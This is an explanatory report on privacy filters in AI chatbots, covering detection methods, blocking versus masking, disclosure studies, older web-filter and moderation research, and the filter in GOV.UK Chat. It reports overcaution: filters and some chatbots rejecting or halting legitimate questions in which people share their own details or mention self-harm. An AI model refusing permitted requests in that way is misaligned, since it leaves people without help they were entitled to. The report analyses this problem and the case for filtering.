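# When privacy filters block people who share their own sensitive information

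## How personal-data filters work and why organisations use them

A personal-data filter is software that searches text for personal data and acts on what it finds. Personal data is information that identifies a person or relates to an identifiable one, and technical documents often call it personally identifiable information (PII). Organisations that run AI chatbots often place a filter between the user and the language model. An input filter checks the user's message before the model answers, and an output filter checks the answer. Organisations use these filters to keep personal data out of logs and training data and to avoid disclosing it to strangers. But people also share their own personal data with chatbots on purpose, because they want help with an illness, a debt or a court case. This is called self-disclosure, and a filter that tests only for personal data will block it too.

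Suppose someone sends this invented message to a chatbot that answers questions about health insurance:

> I'm 58 and I have multiple sclerosis. My insurer has refused to pay for the infusions my neurologist prescribed. My member number is 7302 1185 4096 2213. How do I appeal?

The member number is an identifier, a piece of personal data that points to one person. The diagnosis is sensitive information, which an employer could use against the sender even without the number. The age is harmless alone. The diagnosis matters a great deal to the answer, because an appeal against a refused claim often depends on whether the treatment is medically necessary. The age may also matter, because it can determine which insurance rules apply. The number matters only if the chatbot can look up the claim.

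### What the detectors find

The simplest detector is a pattern, a rule that describes the shape of an identifier, such as nine digits for an American social security number or a string with an @ sign in the middle for an email address. Microsoft's *PII entities supported by Presidio* lists the data types that Presidio, an open-source detector, can find, from card numbers and bank accounts to Singaporean identity cards and Indian vehicle registrations. For most of them, Presidio also takes nearby words into account. The list has no entry for a diagnosis, an age or a private insurer's member number, so Presidio would miss the most sensitive fact in the message. But the member number has sixteen digits, so it could match the entry for payment cards, which covers numbers of 12 to 19 digits, or the one for American bank accounts, which covers 8 to 17.

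A filter that only counts digits can mistake order numbers, courier tracking codes, and even a fourteen-digit date and time for payment cards. To reduce these errors, filters use the Luhn checksum, a test built into card numbers to catch typing mistakes. The test doubles every second digit from the right, subtracts nine from any result with two digits, and adds the results to the remaining digits. On a valid card the total ends in zero. In the member number above, the doubled digits contribute 37 and the others 22, for a total of 59, so a card filter that applies the test would not flag it. If the last digit were 4 instead of 3, the total would be 60 and the filter would flag the number as a card. Whatever the first fifteen digits are, exactly one of the ten possible last digits brings the total to a multiple of ten, so the test removes about nine in ten random matches. Microsoft's *Credit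 card number* documents a detector in the company's compliance software that requires 14 to 19 digits that pass the test.

Real numbers are not random, though, and some everyday ones pass the Luhn check more often than chance would predict. Mobile phone serial numbers, for example, have a Luhn digit of their own. In *checksum-validated PII guardrail plugins (Luhn for credit cards, MOD-97 for IBANs)*, a feature request for the web-publishing system Drupal, the developer ajv009 ran a bare card pattern over book numbers, barcodes, timestamps and similar data. The developer counted 21 false matches, of which Luhn removed only 14. The book number of *Atomic Habits*, for instance, passes the check. The test was too small and hand-picked to give an estimate for real traffic. International bank account numbers (IBANs) have a stricter checksum, which random strings pass about once in 97 tries, and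 in the same test it removed all 12 false IBAN matches.

A checksum helps only with identifiers that have one. Presidio's entry for US bank account numbers lists only the number's format and the surrounding words, with no checksum, so a filter could rule out the member number as a card number and still flag it as a bank account number.

A trained entity recogniser instead learns from labelled text which words belong to a name, an address or an account number. In April 2026 OpenAI released one called Privacy Filter as a free download, with a model card that explains how it works (OpenAI, 2026). The model reads the text in a single pass and sorts every token, which is a word or part of one, into one of 33 classes. One class is background. The other 32 come from eight categories, such as private person, private phone and account number, each with four tags that show whether a token begins, continues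 or ends an item, or is the whole item. The filter then picks the most plausible sequence of tags, so that a phone number is marked as one item rather than three fragments.

The model relies heavily on surrounding words. In OpenAI's synthetic tests, it found 92% of phone numbers when a phrase such as "my home landline number" came first, and 32% when the number stood by itself. In the insurance message, "my member number is" would point towards the account-number category, which covers account identifiers of any kind. The diagnosis would stay, since none of the eight categories covers health. Context does not prevent every mistake. OpenAI's announcement of the model includes a masked business email in which a project's file number is labelled as an account number and a product's launch date as a private date.

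Other filters send the message to a general-purpose language model with written instructions for judging it. The model can consider facts together, while a detector that labels items one at a time does not. This matters because a city, a rare disease and an employer may each be harmless alone but together identify one person. *Chatbot Confessions*, a 2026 paper by Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues in the Proceedings on Privacy Enhancing Technologies, used a language model as the judge for this reason. A language model can also follow an instruction about whose data to flag, which a filter that counts digits cannot do. However, language models are slower. The one used in the paper, running on one machine, took about 219 hours to process 100,342 conversations.

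### Block, mask or record

A service's response to a detection affects the sender more than the detector itself does. OpenAI leaves the choice of response to "the surrounding system", and the large cloud vendors offer it as a setting.

Blocking means rejecting the whole message because of something in it. The person with multiple sclerosis gets a notice instead of an answer, and may have to guess which part caused the block. They could reasonably guess that it was the diagnosis and delete it, but the diagnosis was not the cause.

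Masking replaces the detected item with a label and lets the rest through. The model then receives the age, the diagnosis, the refusal, the question and the words "My member number is {ACCOUNT_NUMBER}". It can explain the appeal just as well as it could with the real number. Masking makes the answer worse when the label covers something the answer depends on. If the service had added a category for diagnoses, the model would have had to explain the appeal without knowing the disease or the treatment.

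A service can also let the message through unchanged and have the filter only log the detection for an administrator. Any privacy benefit depends on what the log contains, because a log that quotes the detected number creates another copy of it.

The protection a filter gives also depends on where it runs. If it runs on the organisation's server, the number has already left the sender's computer when the filter rejects it, so the block only keeps it out of the model, the conversation history and the backups. OpenAI's model is small enough to run on a laptop or in a web browser, so a service could mask the number before sending anything.

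### The case for filtering

The most direct reason to filter personal data is European law. The General Data Protection Regulation requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose at hand, a principle known as data minimisation. It also bars organisations from processing health data unless a listed condition applies, such as explicit consent. American health-privacy rules hold hospitals and insurers to a comparable "minimum necessary" standard. An organisation that never collects a member number does not have to justify holding it, secure it, or find and erase it on request. The case for filtering is even stronger for third-party data, meaning personal data about someone other than the user, because that person has not agreed to share it, as when someone pastes their sister's medical letter into a chatbot.

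Minimisation, however, means limiting data to what the purpose requires, which does not by itself favour blocking. An appeal requires the diagnosis but not the number, so an organisation can meet the principle by masking the number and still answer the question. Blocking makes more sense if the organisation has no lawful ground for handling health details or cannot remove them reliably.

The second reason for filtering is that intruders can steal whatever a service stores, courts can demand it and employees can read it. Zaman and Garimella (2026) note in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* that chatbot logs now also reach researchers, public datasets and advertising systems. Memory features keep what people type for longer. In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) examined 7,051 entries that ChatGPT had saved on 766 users in Brazil, India,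 Nigeria and Pakistan. About 41% contained health information. Users had asked ChatGPT to remember something in fewer than 5% of cases; the system had extracted the other entries from ordinary conversation, sometimes recording a passing symptom as a lasting trait.

Memory may also change what people say next. In *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (October 2026), Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin had a language model play 300 users, with profiles from American census records, through 80 conversations each with an assistant. In opening messages, the simulated users stated a personal attribute, such as their age or income, about equally often with or without memory. In later messages, they did so 18.5% of the time with memory and 12.1% without. The assistant brought up what it had stored, or took it for granted, and the user confirmed it. A pilot with eight human participants gave results in the same direction.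 The percentages describe simulated people, so they are better evidence for the mechanism than for the size of its effect among real ones.

That experiment only partly supports the use of filters. Rejecting every user message that stated or hinted at an attribute of the user reduced what the stored record revealed, but lost nearly all the improvement in answers that memory had brought. The remedy that worked best was to leave the user's messages unchanged and instruct the assistant not to state or presuppose the user's attributes. This reduced exposure to about the level without memory and kept most of the improvement.

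Removing identifiers also does not make a stored history anonymous. Zaman and Garimella removed every message in which their software found an explicit demographic statement, then asked a language model to guess the users' demographics from the rest. It identified the correct country for 95% of the Indian users and 53% of the Pakistani users, but misclassified nearly half the women as men. Filtering out identifiers protects well against the theft of a card number but much less well against profiling.

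### When private conversations became public

Accidental publication is the best-measured harm. ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot let users create a public link to a conversation. Search engines indexed many of these links and web archives kept copies, and the public backlash suggests that many users had expected neither. In August 2025 Mollaeefar and colleagues located 123,961 links and retrieved 102,627 conversations. They discarded the chatbots' replies and processed the users' messages in two stages. They first used pattern matching to replace items such as email addresses, phone numbers and social security numbers with coded placeholders. A language model running on their own hardware then searched for what the patterns had missed, such as a mention of an illness or an employer. It sorted what it found into 44 types and scored each item for sensitivity, how directly it identified someone,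 and whether the text gave an actual value or only mentioned one.

Of the 100,342 conversations that completed the analysis, 8,131 contained at least one disclosure, about 8%. Together they held 9,623:

| Type of data | Disclosures |
|---|---|
| Location, mostly addresses | 3,485 |
| Profile details such as names and jobs | 2,217 |
| Government, account and similar identifiers | 1,030 |
| Contact details | 829 |
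| Financial data | 447 |
| Health | 327 |
| Passwords, access keys and similar | 250 |

Most of the remaining disclosures spanned several types. The model rated 7,327 of all the disclosures as low risk, 1,984 as high and 247 as critical. The critical class is for things like working passwords, account details and health records with a name attached.

Three privacy experts checked the model against their own reading of 200 conversations. It had flagged ordinary city names too readily, so the location count is probably too high. The overall 8% is more likely too low, because the experts found disclosures in 31 of the 117 checked conversations where the model had found none. People also choose which conversations to share, and those they never meant to show anyone may well contain more disclosures.

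The study supports input filters less strongly than its numbers appear to, because these people were harmed through the shared link. A scan at the moment of sharing could have caught the same addresses without affecting unshared conversations. Mollaeefar and colleagues recommend such a scan, along with warnings while the user types. They also found that in long conversations containing disclosures, 60% of the disclosures came in the last quarter, so a blocking filter would tend to act after the person had already explained most of the problem.

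### Counting the people a filter stops

Any detector misses some items it should flag and flags some it shouldn't. Engineers measure these errors with three ratios. Precision is the share of flagged items that were flagged correctly. Recall is the share of items needing a flag that the detector found. The false-positive rate is the share of clean items that it flagged. In the check of 200 conversations, the language model flagged 83 and the experts agreed with 69 of those flags, a precision of 0.83. The experts found disclosures in 100 conversations, including those 69, so recall was 0.69. The model wrongly flagged 14 of the 100 clean conversations, a false-positive rate of 14%.

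The same detector can score very differently on different text. OpenAI reports a token-level precision of 0.94 and recall of 0.98 for Privacy Filter on a large synthetic benchmark. On a collection of synthetic medical and legal questions, the figures fell to 0.41 and 0.80, partly because the second benchmark counts only the asker's own details as personal data, so correctly detecting a doctor's or landlord's name is scored as an error. After further training on a tenth of that benchmark's training examples, the model reached 0.96 on both measures. A detector can evidently learn to distinguish the asker's details from other people's, at least in synthetic text, but Privacy Filter does not do so as shipped.

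An invented example shows why that distinction matters more than accuracy. A service receives 1,000,000 messages, and 40,000 of them contain an identifier. In 95% of these, the identifier is the user's own. The detector catches 95% of the messages with identifiers, whether or not the identifier is the user's own, and wrongly flags 2% of the messages without one. The service blocks every flagged message.

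| Invented example | Messages | Flagged and blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Contains the user's own identifier | 38,000 | 36,100 |
| Contains someone else's identifier | 2,000 | 1,900 |
| Contains no identifier | 960,000 | 19,200 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 57,200 |

Of the 57,200 messages the filter flagged, 38,000 contained identifiers, a precision of 66%. The other 19,200 were detection errors. A wrongful block is any block of a legitimate request, even if the detection was correct. If the people who gave their own details were asking for legitimate help, the service wrongly blocked 55,300 messages. Only about a third of these were the detection errors that an engineer would naturally try to fix. A detector that never flagged a clean message would still block the 36,100 people whose own details it correctly detected. Perfect recall would catch the last 100 messages with someone else's data, but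 it would also block another 1,900 self-disclosures. Masking identifiers instead of blocking messages would let all of these questions reach the model.

How far this applies to a real service depends first on how many messages contain identifiers, and the invented 4% is high for a general chatbot. Studies of disclosure disagree widely because they count different things. For *Trust No Bot* (2024), Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues ran a commercial detector over a sample of WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who received free chatbot access in return for sharing them. It flagged more than 70% of the queries. That figure includes organisations, fictional characters and some errors. The detector labelled scraps of code as web addresses, and none of the strings it labelled as international bank account numbers were correct. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) reports personal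 data in 35% of conversations and 22% of turns. Zaman and Garimella found it in 34.5% of 1.24 million messages from donated ChatGPT histories.

Most of what people disclose is background. In the donated histories, work and education made up a quarter of the flagged messages. Zaman and Hoque, who used data from the same donors, found personal health information in 21.3% of 179,057 conversations. The most common kind was an age, gender or job that the user gave as context for a health question, like the "I'm 58" in the insurance message. Only 632 conversations contained a patient number, record number or similar identifier, though the count may have missed some because software had removed many names and phone numbers when the files were uploaded. Identifiers were also rare in Zaman and Garimella's figures, where messages whose main content was a personal identifier made up 2% of the flagged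 messages, or about 0.7% of all messages.

If 0.7% of messages contain identifiers, the same detector would block about 6,300 self-disclosures and nearly 19,900 messages with no identifier. Three quarters of the wrongful blocks would then be detection errors, and a better detector would help a great deal. The two groups are equal when about 2.2% of messages contain identifiers. A general chatbot may well fall below 2.2%, though its true share is probably above 0.7%, because Zaman and Garimella gave each message a single category and could have counted a member number inside a question about illness as health. A chatbot for insurance claims or tax returns, where people expect to quote a reference number, could easily exceed 2.2%. So could any service that counts locations as personal data, since *Bowling with ChatGPT* found those in 12.9% of turns.

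The other assumption is that 95% of the identifiers belong to the user. The true share could be much lower without changing the result, because at the invented rate of 4%, self-disclosures outnumber detection errors as long as slightly more than half of the identifiers are the user's own. Real figures for that share are harder to find. Mollaeefar and colleagues counted 1,492 disclosures of names in the public conversations, but that count includes both people who named themselves and people who named someone else.

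## Web filters and platform moderation before chatbots

Long before chatbots, web filters blocked people who had questions about their own health. The best early measurements come from American schools and libraries. The Children's Internet Protection Act, signed in December 2000, required those that took federal money for internet access to install software that blocked obscene images, child pornography and, on computers that minors used, images "harmful to minors". No program could apply the legal tests for these categories. Heins, Cho and Feldman (2006) report in *Internet Filters*, a review for the Brennan Center for Justice, that filter companies relied largely on matching words and phrases, so their products blocked pages about breast cancer and Middlesex County.

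While the American Library Association fought the law in court, the Kaiser Family Foundation, a health charity, paid $200,000 to test how much health information the filters blocked. The foundation published sexual-health pages and wanted to know how much of its work students and library users couldn't reach, according to the Associated Press's *Net Filters Can Block Health Sites*. The results came out in December 2002 in the foundation's *See No Evil* and in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*.

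### What stricter settings blocked

Researchers at the University of Michigan imitated a teenager's searches by entering 24 health terms and six pornographic ones into six search engines. Two raters judged 2,467 of the 3,987 resulting sites to be health information, 516 to be pornography and 1,004 to be neither. Yahoo's and Google's directories of health sites for teenagers supplied another 586, for a total of 3,053 health sites.

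The researchers then tested six filters common in schools and libraries: SmartFilter, 8e6, Websense, Cyber Patrol, Symantec Web Security and N2H2. *See No Evil*, The Communication Initiative's summary of the study, describes the three settings they used for each filter. The least restrictive was meant to block only pornography. The intermediate setting followed the choices of one state-wide school network and added subjects such as nudity, drugs and hate material. The most restrictive covered anything a school or library might plausibly block, including tobacco, swimsuits and dating. The team also tested AOL's parental controls, a home product, at two settings and got similar results.

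| Setting | Pornography blocked | Health sites blocked | Non-pornographic results blocked for "condoms", "safe sex" and "gay" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least restrictive | 87% | 1.4% | about 10% |
| Intermediate | 90% | about 5% | 20–27% |
| Most restrictive | 91% | 24% | 50–60% |

Moving from the loosest setting to the strictest blocked about 21 more of the 516 pornographic sites and about 690 more of the 3,053 health sites, or about 33 health sites for each additional pornographic one. Most of the additional blocking of health sites came in the last step, which raised the share of pornographic sites blocked by one percentage point and the share of health sites blocked by 19 points. The ratio depends on the mix of sites tested, which included six times as many health sites as pornographic ones, but the percentages in the table do not.

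The filters blocked sexual health sites much more often than health sites in general, with 9% blocked at the loosest setting and 50% at the strictest. They blocked more search results for "safe sex" or "condoms" than for "birth control" or "herpes". Sites blocked at the loosest setting included Columbia University's sex education site and a federal page on sexually transmitted diseases. The intermediate setting blocked a directory of suicide-prevention hotlines and a lung cancer site. The strictest blocked a guide to breastfeeding, a government diabetes page and the women's health pages of the journal that published the study.

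The average also doesn't show how much the filters differed. At the loosest setting, at least one filter blocked 33% of the health sites that came up for "safe sex", and 91% at the strictest. So what students could read depended partly on which filter their school had bought.

A filter could do this and still look accurate. At the loosest setting, about nine in ten of the pornographic and health sites that the filters blocked were pornographic, yet the filters also blocked a tenth of the results for "safe sex". Paul Resnick, who co-wrote the study, had objected to evaluations of library filters because the share of blocks that are wrong does not measure how much health education a library's visitors lose. The 1.4% is closer to what a library needs because it is the share of health sites that were blocked, but it too averages over subjects that the filters treated very differently.

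Both sides of the court fight found support in the study. The researchers concluded that filters at the loosest setting were a minor obstacle for teenagers, smaller than bad spelling or poor search skills. A spokesman for N2H2, which made one of the filters, said the study had "laid to rest" the complaint that filters block health information. Heins and colleagues replied that some blocked pages might have no substitute, and that even a 1.4% blocking rate could mean thousands of blocked sites across the web.

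A better reason to doubt the reassuring figure is that hardly any of the institutions surveyed used the setting behind it. KHN's *Internet Filters Often Block Sex Education Sites, Study Says* reports that the researchers also asked 20 school districts and library systems how they configured their filters, and only one had chosen the least restrictive level. The sample is small, but it suggests that the intermediate row of the table is a better guide to what students encountered. The researchers argued that the choice of setting was a policy decision and should not be left to network administrators.

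The study counted pages, so it doesn't show how many people gave up and how many found the answer on another site. In a Kaiser survey a year earlier, nearly half of 15- to 17-year-olds who had looked for health information online said a filter had kept them from a non-pornographic site, according to PBS NewsHour's *Internet Filters Can Block Health Information, Study Says* (2002). For people without internet at home, a school or library computer could be the only one available. Caroline Richardson, a physician who co-wrote the study, pointed out that these people were also at higher risk of some of the illnesses they might want to read about.

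The Supreme Court upheld the law in 2003, and filtering spread. In 2002 about 73% of public schools had a filter. By 2024 virtually all school districts bought one, according to *Schools were just supposed to block porn* (2024), by the news site The Markup. Its reporters requested records from districts and found that filters blocked sex education, abortion information and resources for LGBTQ teenagers, including suicide prevention. The Markup's *How we investigated web censorship in schools* (2024) shows that districts often blocked the LGBTQ sites by blocking whole categories with names like "human sexuality". Two decades of better software had not removed the problem, because a category that broad includes health pages even when the software sorts every page correctly.

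In a more recent survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, about half of teachers said their schools blocked information on sexual orientation and reproductive health, according to The Markup's *Online censorship in schools is more pervasive than expected, new data shows* (2025). Three quarters said students used workarounds to reach the unfiltered internet. The survey recorded teachers' impressions and did not test the filters, so its results cannot be compared with the 2002 percentages.

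### When platforms removed what people wrote about themselves

Web filters stopped people from reading, but social media platforms could also take down what people had written about their own lives, and sometimes their whole accounts. Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues (2021) studied who this happened to in *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences*. They asked 909 American adults whether, in the past year, a platform had taken down their content or account for reasons they disagreed with. They deliberately included many people of colour, transgender people and other LGBTQ people, along with extra conservatives.

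Overall, 29% of respondents reported losing content and 12% reported losing an account. Transgender respondents were more likely than cisgender ones to report losing content (46% vs. 26%) or an account (19% vs. 10%). Conservatives were also more likely than political moderates to report losing content (34% vs. 25%) or an account (21% vs. 10%). Black respondents reported losing accounts more often than white respondents (16% vs. 10%), but the difference for content was not statistically significant. The gaps for transgender people were the most robust when the researchers adjusted for age, income, education and politics. Their odds of losing content were about three times those of other respondents, and their odds of losing an account were about four times as high.

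The three groups had similar rates of removal but lost different kinds of content. In a second survey, 207 people from these groups described what they had lost, and two researchers compared the descriptions with the platforms' rules. Of the 70 conservatives, 14 described plainly false information, 10 described nudity that broke the rules and 7 described hate speech. Of the 66 transgender participants, 14 had lost posts that were removed as "adult" content but seemed to follow the rules. One had posted a selfie with a taped chest, and another had shared an educational blog about genital surgery. Of the 100 Black participants, 11 had lost posts about racism or racial justice.

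Some of these posts disclosed sensitive information about the people who wrote them. One man came out as transgender on Facebook and the post disappeared within an hour. Another participant lost a post that said "Men are trash", which they had written about their own sexual assault. Only three people described removals that the researchers coded as transgender content, three described surgery content and six described queer content. These accounts show that platforms removed people's posts about themselves, or at least that people experienced it that way, but they are too few to show much about how often it happened.

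These findings rest on users' reports. Haimson and colleagues had no access to the platforms' records, so they could not check whether a removal had happened or why. They asked only about removals that people disagreed with, so a group that objects more readily would appear to suffer more, as would a group that posts more. About 14% of those who described lost content did not know who had removed it, and some blamed a platform for what a volunteer moderator had probably done. Mayworm et al. observe that users often form folk theories about removals that nobody has explained to them. Rule-breaking was judged from the participants' own accounts by Haimson's team, whose members note that they are all politically liberal. The survey dates from autumn 2020, when the pandemic, an American election and the murder of George Floyd filled people's feeds.

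Interviews give a better idea of how removals affect people. For *Conformity of Eating Disorders through Content Moderation*, Feuston, Taylor and Piper (2020) observed online eating-disorder communities for two years and interviewed 20 adults who had lost posts, accounts or whole communities. They recruited 12 through Craigslist advertisements and most of the others through Reddit and a support forum. Seventeen of the 20 were women. Some were recovering, some were relapsing and some had never been diagnosed.

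Several users had kept their accounts as diaries. Andrea reread her old posts during recovery and could see that she no longer had 50 obsessive thoughts a day about weighing herself. Grace posted about trying to regain weight, and Instagram took down her selfie because she looked too thin, which left her feeling "unworthy to be seen". Dani lost her Tumblr blog and contact with the few people there who had offered to talk. She opened new accounts but mostly stopped posting. After Reddit banned the forum r/ProED in November 2018, one former member wrote that they had been trying to recover and now wanted to purge. Platforms tended to offer a helpline number in place of what they removed. Marie got the number after losing an account she had kept for nearly a decade, and felt "insulted". The same pattern appears in chatbots that stop when a user mentions self-harm.

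Feuston and colleagues interviewed only people who had experienced moderation, so their study cannot show how common such losses are or how many readers the removals protected. Some of the removed posts were also less innocent than Grace's selfie. One interviewee, Christy, had posted "thinspiration", images that present extreme thinness as a goal.

### Harm to other readers

Platforms had serious reason to worry that some posts about eating disorders could draw other vulnerable people into starving themselves. According to Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Studies*, the *Huffington Post* published an exposé of thinspiration blogs in 2012, many of them on Tumblr. Tumblr responded by banning blogs that promoted self-harm, a category in which it included eating-disorder blogs. *Safe Spaces or Toxic Places* (2024), which compares eating-disorder discussions on Twitter/X, Reddit and TikTok,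 starts from a similar concern that platforms can support people but also amplify posts that glorify the illness.

The people being moderated often shared this worry. One Tumblr user told followers that the blog was a place to vent and cope, but feared it might "mess up some other kid". Rose, who was in recovery, could use Twitter safely only because others in her community put warnings on posts about food and weight. Even a recovery diary can harm readers if it lists calories or kilograms, since they may take the numbers as a target. So a platform that leaves up every sincere account of an illness will hurt some readers.

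The disagreement is mostly about whether posts should be removed. Feuston and colleagues favour content warnings, and Haimson and colleagues suggest blurring explicit images and applying different rules to private groups than to public timelines. Photographs of surgery may be unwelcome in a general feed but be what members of a support group came to see. These measures all leave the post up and change who sees it or how suddenly they see it.

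### A private question has no audience

Someone recovering from anorexia might type a day's meals and their calories into a chatbot and ask whether it is enough to regain weight. Those numbers could have harmed a stranger who saw them on Tumblr, but no stranger reads them in a private conversation, and the chatbot needs them to answer. A content warning would be pointless because it could only warn the person who wrote the message. The risk to other readers is the strongest argument for removing such a post, but it gives almost no support for blocking the question.

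Other people can still read the conversation if the user later shares a link to it. The chatbot's reply could also harm the user, for instance by helping them to eat less. That is a reason to answer carefully, and the calorie figures make the danger easier to notice. Schools had a comparable reason for filtering the web, since they wanted to protect students from what they might see. A filter that rejects a message for containing personal data doesn't protect the user in this way, because the user wrote the message.

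Providers have reason to limit what they store even when a message has no audience, because they still receive it. This reason is as strong for a private question as for a public post, and in one respect stronger, because people may tell a chatbot things they would never publish. Limiting storage is nearly the opposite of what the platforms did. Andrea and Dani wanted to keep their diaries, but when a platform deletes an account, the user loses their copy even if the platform keeps its own. To reduce the risk from storage, a provider has to limit its own copy by masking identifiers or deleting the conversation soon afterwards, and it can do either after answering the question.

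## GOV.UK Chat: a government assistant that rejects questions with contact or card details

GOV.UK Chat, the British government's AI assistant, limits what it stores by rejecting some questions before answering them. People use it in the GOV.UK app to ask about tax, benefits, visas and other government business, and it answers from guidance that departments publish on the GOV.UK website. The Government Digital Service, which runs the website and the app, built the assistant and described its filter in *GOV.UK Chat*, a transparency record dated 7 October 2025. British public bodies use these records to explain their algorithmic tools. This one covers a four-week test with up to 2,000 people.

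### The path of a question

Before a question reaches any language model, software checks it against a set of patterns. The record lists phone numbers, email addresses and card numbers as examples of what the patterns catch, but doesn't give a full list. If any pattern matches, the system rejects the whole question and tells the user. The system saves a question only after it passes this check, so the database should hold no copy of a rejected question.

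GOV.UK Chat stores each accepted question and its answer in an encrypted database for 12 months. Authorised members of the AI team can read the question, and the team also analyses questions and answers in BigQuery, a Google data service. Users can clear a conversation from their phones, but the copy on the server remains for the full 12 months, according to the Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat* privacy notice.

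Language models handle the next steps. One step checks for jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick the assistant into a harmful or inappropriate reply. Another, the question router, identifies the type of request and chooses how to respond, as the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) explains. The types include greetings, requests for advice, which the assistant does not give, and questions that the guidance can answer. To answer these questions, the system searches GOV.UK for relevant passages, and a Claude model from the American company Anthropic writes a reply based on them. If the guidance covers only part of the question, the user gets a partial answer.

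An output filter then checks the answer. *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, the developers' documentation from April 2026, describes the filter as another call to the language model, which compares the answer with a numbered list of rules and returns the numbers of any rules the answer breaks. The rules include ones on personal data, illegal advice and political rhetoric. If the check finds personal data, the system withholds the answer. So a user whose name got past the patterns could still get no answer if the model repeated the name in its reply.

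### Four questions

The following questions are invented, and the results assume that the patterns work as the record describes and recognise ordinary British phone numbers.

| Question | Match | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Is 0303 123 1113 the right number to complain about how my council used my data? | Phone number | Rejected |
| My application reference is 2026041730958164. How long does a decision take? | Card number | Rejected |
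| I have Parkinson's, I've had to stop work and I owe £7,000 in rent and council tax. What help can I get? | None | Accepted and stored |
| I can't get into jo.marsh@example.com any more. How do I change the email address on my account? | Email address | Rejected |

The phone number in the first question belongs to the Information Commissioner, Britain's data protection regulator, and the Government Digital Service includes it in the assistant's privacy notice. It isn't anyone's personal data, so flagging it is a detection error. Pattern matching can't distinguish a public helpline from a private mobile because both numbers fit the format of a phone number.

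The second question is also a detection error. According to the record, if the system finds 16 digits with no letters between them, "we can safely conclude" that they are a card number. That conclusion is wrong for the reference in the table, which fails the Luhn check and so cannot be a valid card number. There is no mention of such a check in the record, and adding one would let most references of this kind through.

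The filter correctly detects the email address in the fourth question, but the block is still wrongful. The user could write "my old email address" instead and get the same answer. The record doesn't show whether the notice identifies the email address as the cause.

Only the question with the most sensitive information passes. It should pass, because the illness, the job loss and the debts all affect what the person can claim. But the text stays on the server for a year and isn't anonymous. Users sign in with One Login, the government's shared account system, and the app groups each person's questions using a code linked to that sign-in. The privacy notice lists consent as the legal basis for processing what users type. It covers specially protected data, such as health information, only in connection with people who appear on GOV.UK pages, not users who describe their own illness.

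One Login accounts also require an email address, so the government already has one for the person in the fourth question. The filter keeps the address out of the database of conversations, where staff could read it next to the question. This protection is real but limited, because names and street addresses have no fixed format and would probably get past the filter's patterns.

Outside testing confirms that the assistant answers questions about personal circumstances. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which publishes tax guidance for people on low incomes, tried it in May 2026. In LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026), the assistant correctly told a user with £5,000 of bank interest that this was below the £10,000 of savings income at which they would have to register for a tax return. LITRG also asked whether someone with a £33,000 pension had to repay their winter fuel payment.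 The assistant said no, but suggested checking the threshold. Its answer could be wrong for someone with other income, because the charge applies once total taxable income passes £35,000. LITRG advises users to give as much information as possible. In the pension example, it would have helped to include the person's other income, which the patterns would not have blocked.

### "Remove" or reject

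The terms of use would lead users to expect something different from what the record describes. In the Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat* terms and conditions (2025), published on the same day as the record, users agree not to enter personal data and are told that an automatic filter will "remove" certain common forms of it, which sounds like masking. The October 2025 privacy notice also warns that the system will process any personal data "not removed by our filters", and it never mentions rejected questions.

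The privacy notice therefore doesn't settle which version is right. Its October wording was for people testing the app on iPhones and may be out of date, since the notice's landing page now describes a feature for all users of the app. The evidence for rejection is stronger. The record is the only one of these documents that describes the mechanism step by step, and it matches an earlier account in the Government Digital Service's *We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (2024), which says the assistant "prevents" phone numbers and similar data from being entered. The terms may use "remove" loosely, since a rejected phone number does stay out of the system. But the record describes the 2025 test, and the launch announcement of May 2026 says only "filters out", so it is less certain that the public version still rejects the whole question.

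The ban on personal data in the terms is also much broader than the filter. The government's launch press release, *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support*, lists 11 questions that people might ask, beginning with "I've just had a baby. How can the government help me?" A signed-in user who asks this is sharing information about an identifiable person, so anyone who took the terms literally could not ask it. The rule makes sense only if "personal data" means identifiers. Listing the identifiers that the filter looks for would make the terms clearer and probably prevent some rejections.

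### From prototype to launch

GOV.UK Chat has had the filter almost from the start. The team built a first prototype in July 2023 and invited 1,000 people to try it late that year. According to the Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024), nearly 70% of the 157 who answered a survey found the responses useful. The team told testers not to enter personal data and screened their questions for it.

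At that stage the questions went to a model run by OpenAI. Matthew Gregory, the lead data scientist, told a reader that the screening stopped personal data from being "stored or shared", so the filter also kept that data from OpenAI. The assistant now uses Claude models inside cloud accounts that the Government Digital Service controls. Anthropic has no access to the questions, so the filter now mainly keeps personal data out of the 12-month store.

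In January 2024, another reader commented on the Government Digital Service's *Experimenting with how generative AI could help GOV.UK users* (2024) that they had often seen vulnerable people with complex needs "intensely feel the need to share the details of their personal situation" when asking the government for help. The reader thought that choosing whether the assistant should filter out those details or use them to direct people better would be a major decision. Gregory replied that the system had safeguards to filter personal data from questions, but did not address using the details to direct people.

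Two public pilots followed, the first on business pages of the website and the second in the app. The figures for both come from the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). The government then released the assistant to all app users without publicity on 26 March 2026 and announced it on 14 May in the Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026).

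| Stage | Users | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Website pilot, from November 2024 | 10,136 | 23,838 |
| App pilot, 2025 | 641 | 2,670 |
| First seven weeks of public use, 2026 | more than 7,800 | more than 15,000 |

Trendall (2026) reported in *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* that the app had 563,000 registered users in the week of the announcement. Roughly 1.4% of them had therefore tried the assistant by then. Users asked most about tax, driving and transport, and benefits. The team's accuracy score had risen from 76% in its earliest benchmark to 90%, though LITRG's smaller test of tax questions suggested a lower figure. The assistant answered 88% of questions within its scope.

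### No published block rate

The other 12% are probably not questions the filter rejected. In the website pilot, the assistant had failed to answer some unclearly phrased questions, and the team reached 88% after teaching it to ask clarifying questions. The team's quality review in the app pilot covered 1,338 in-scope questions and their answers, presumably taken from the stored conversations, which would not include rejected questions.

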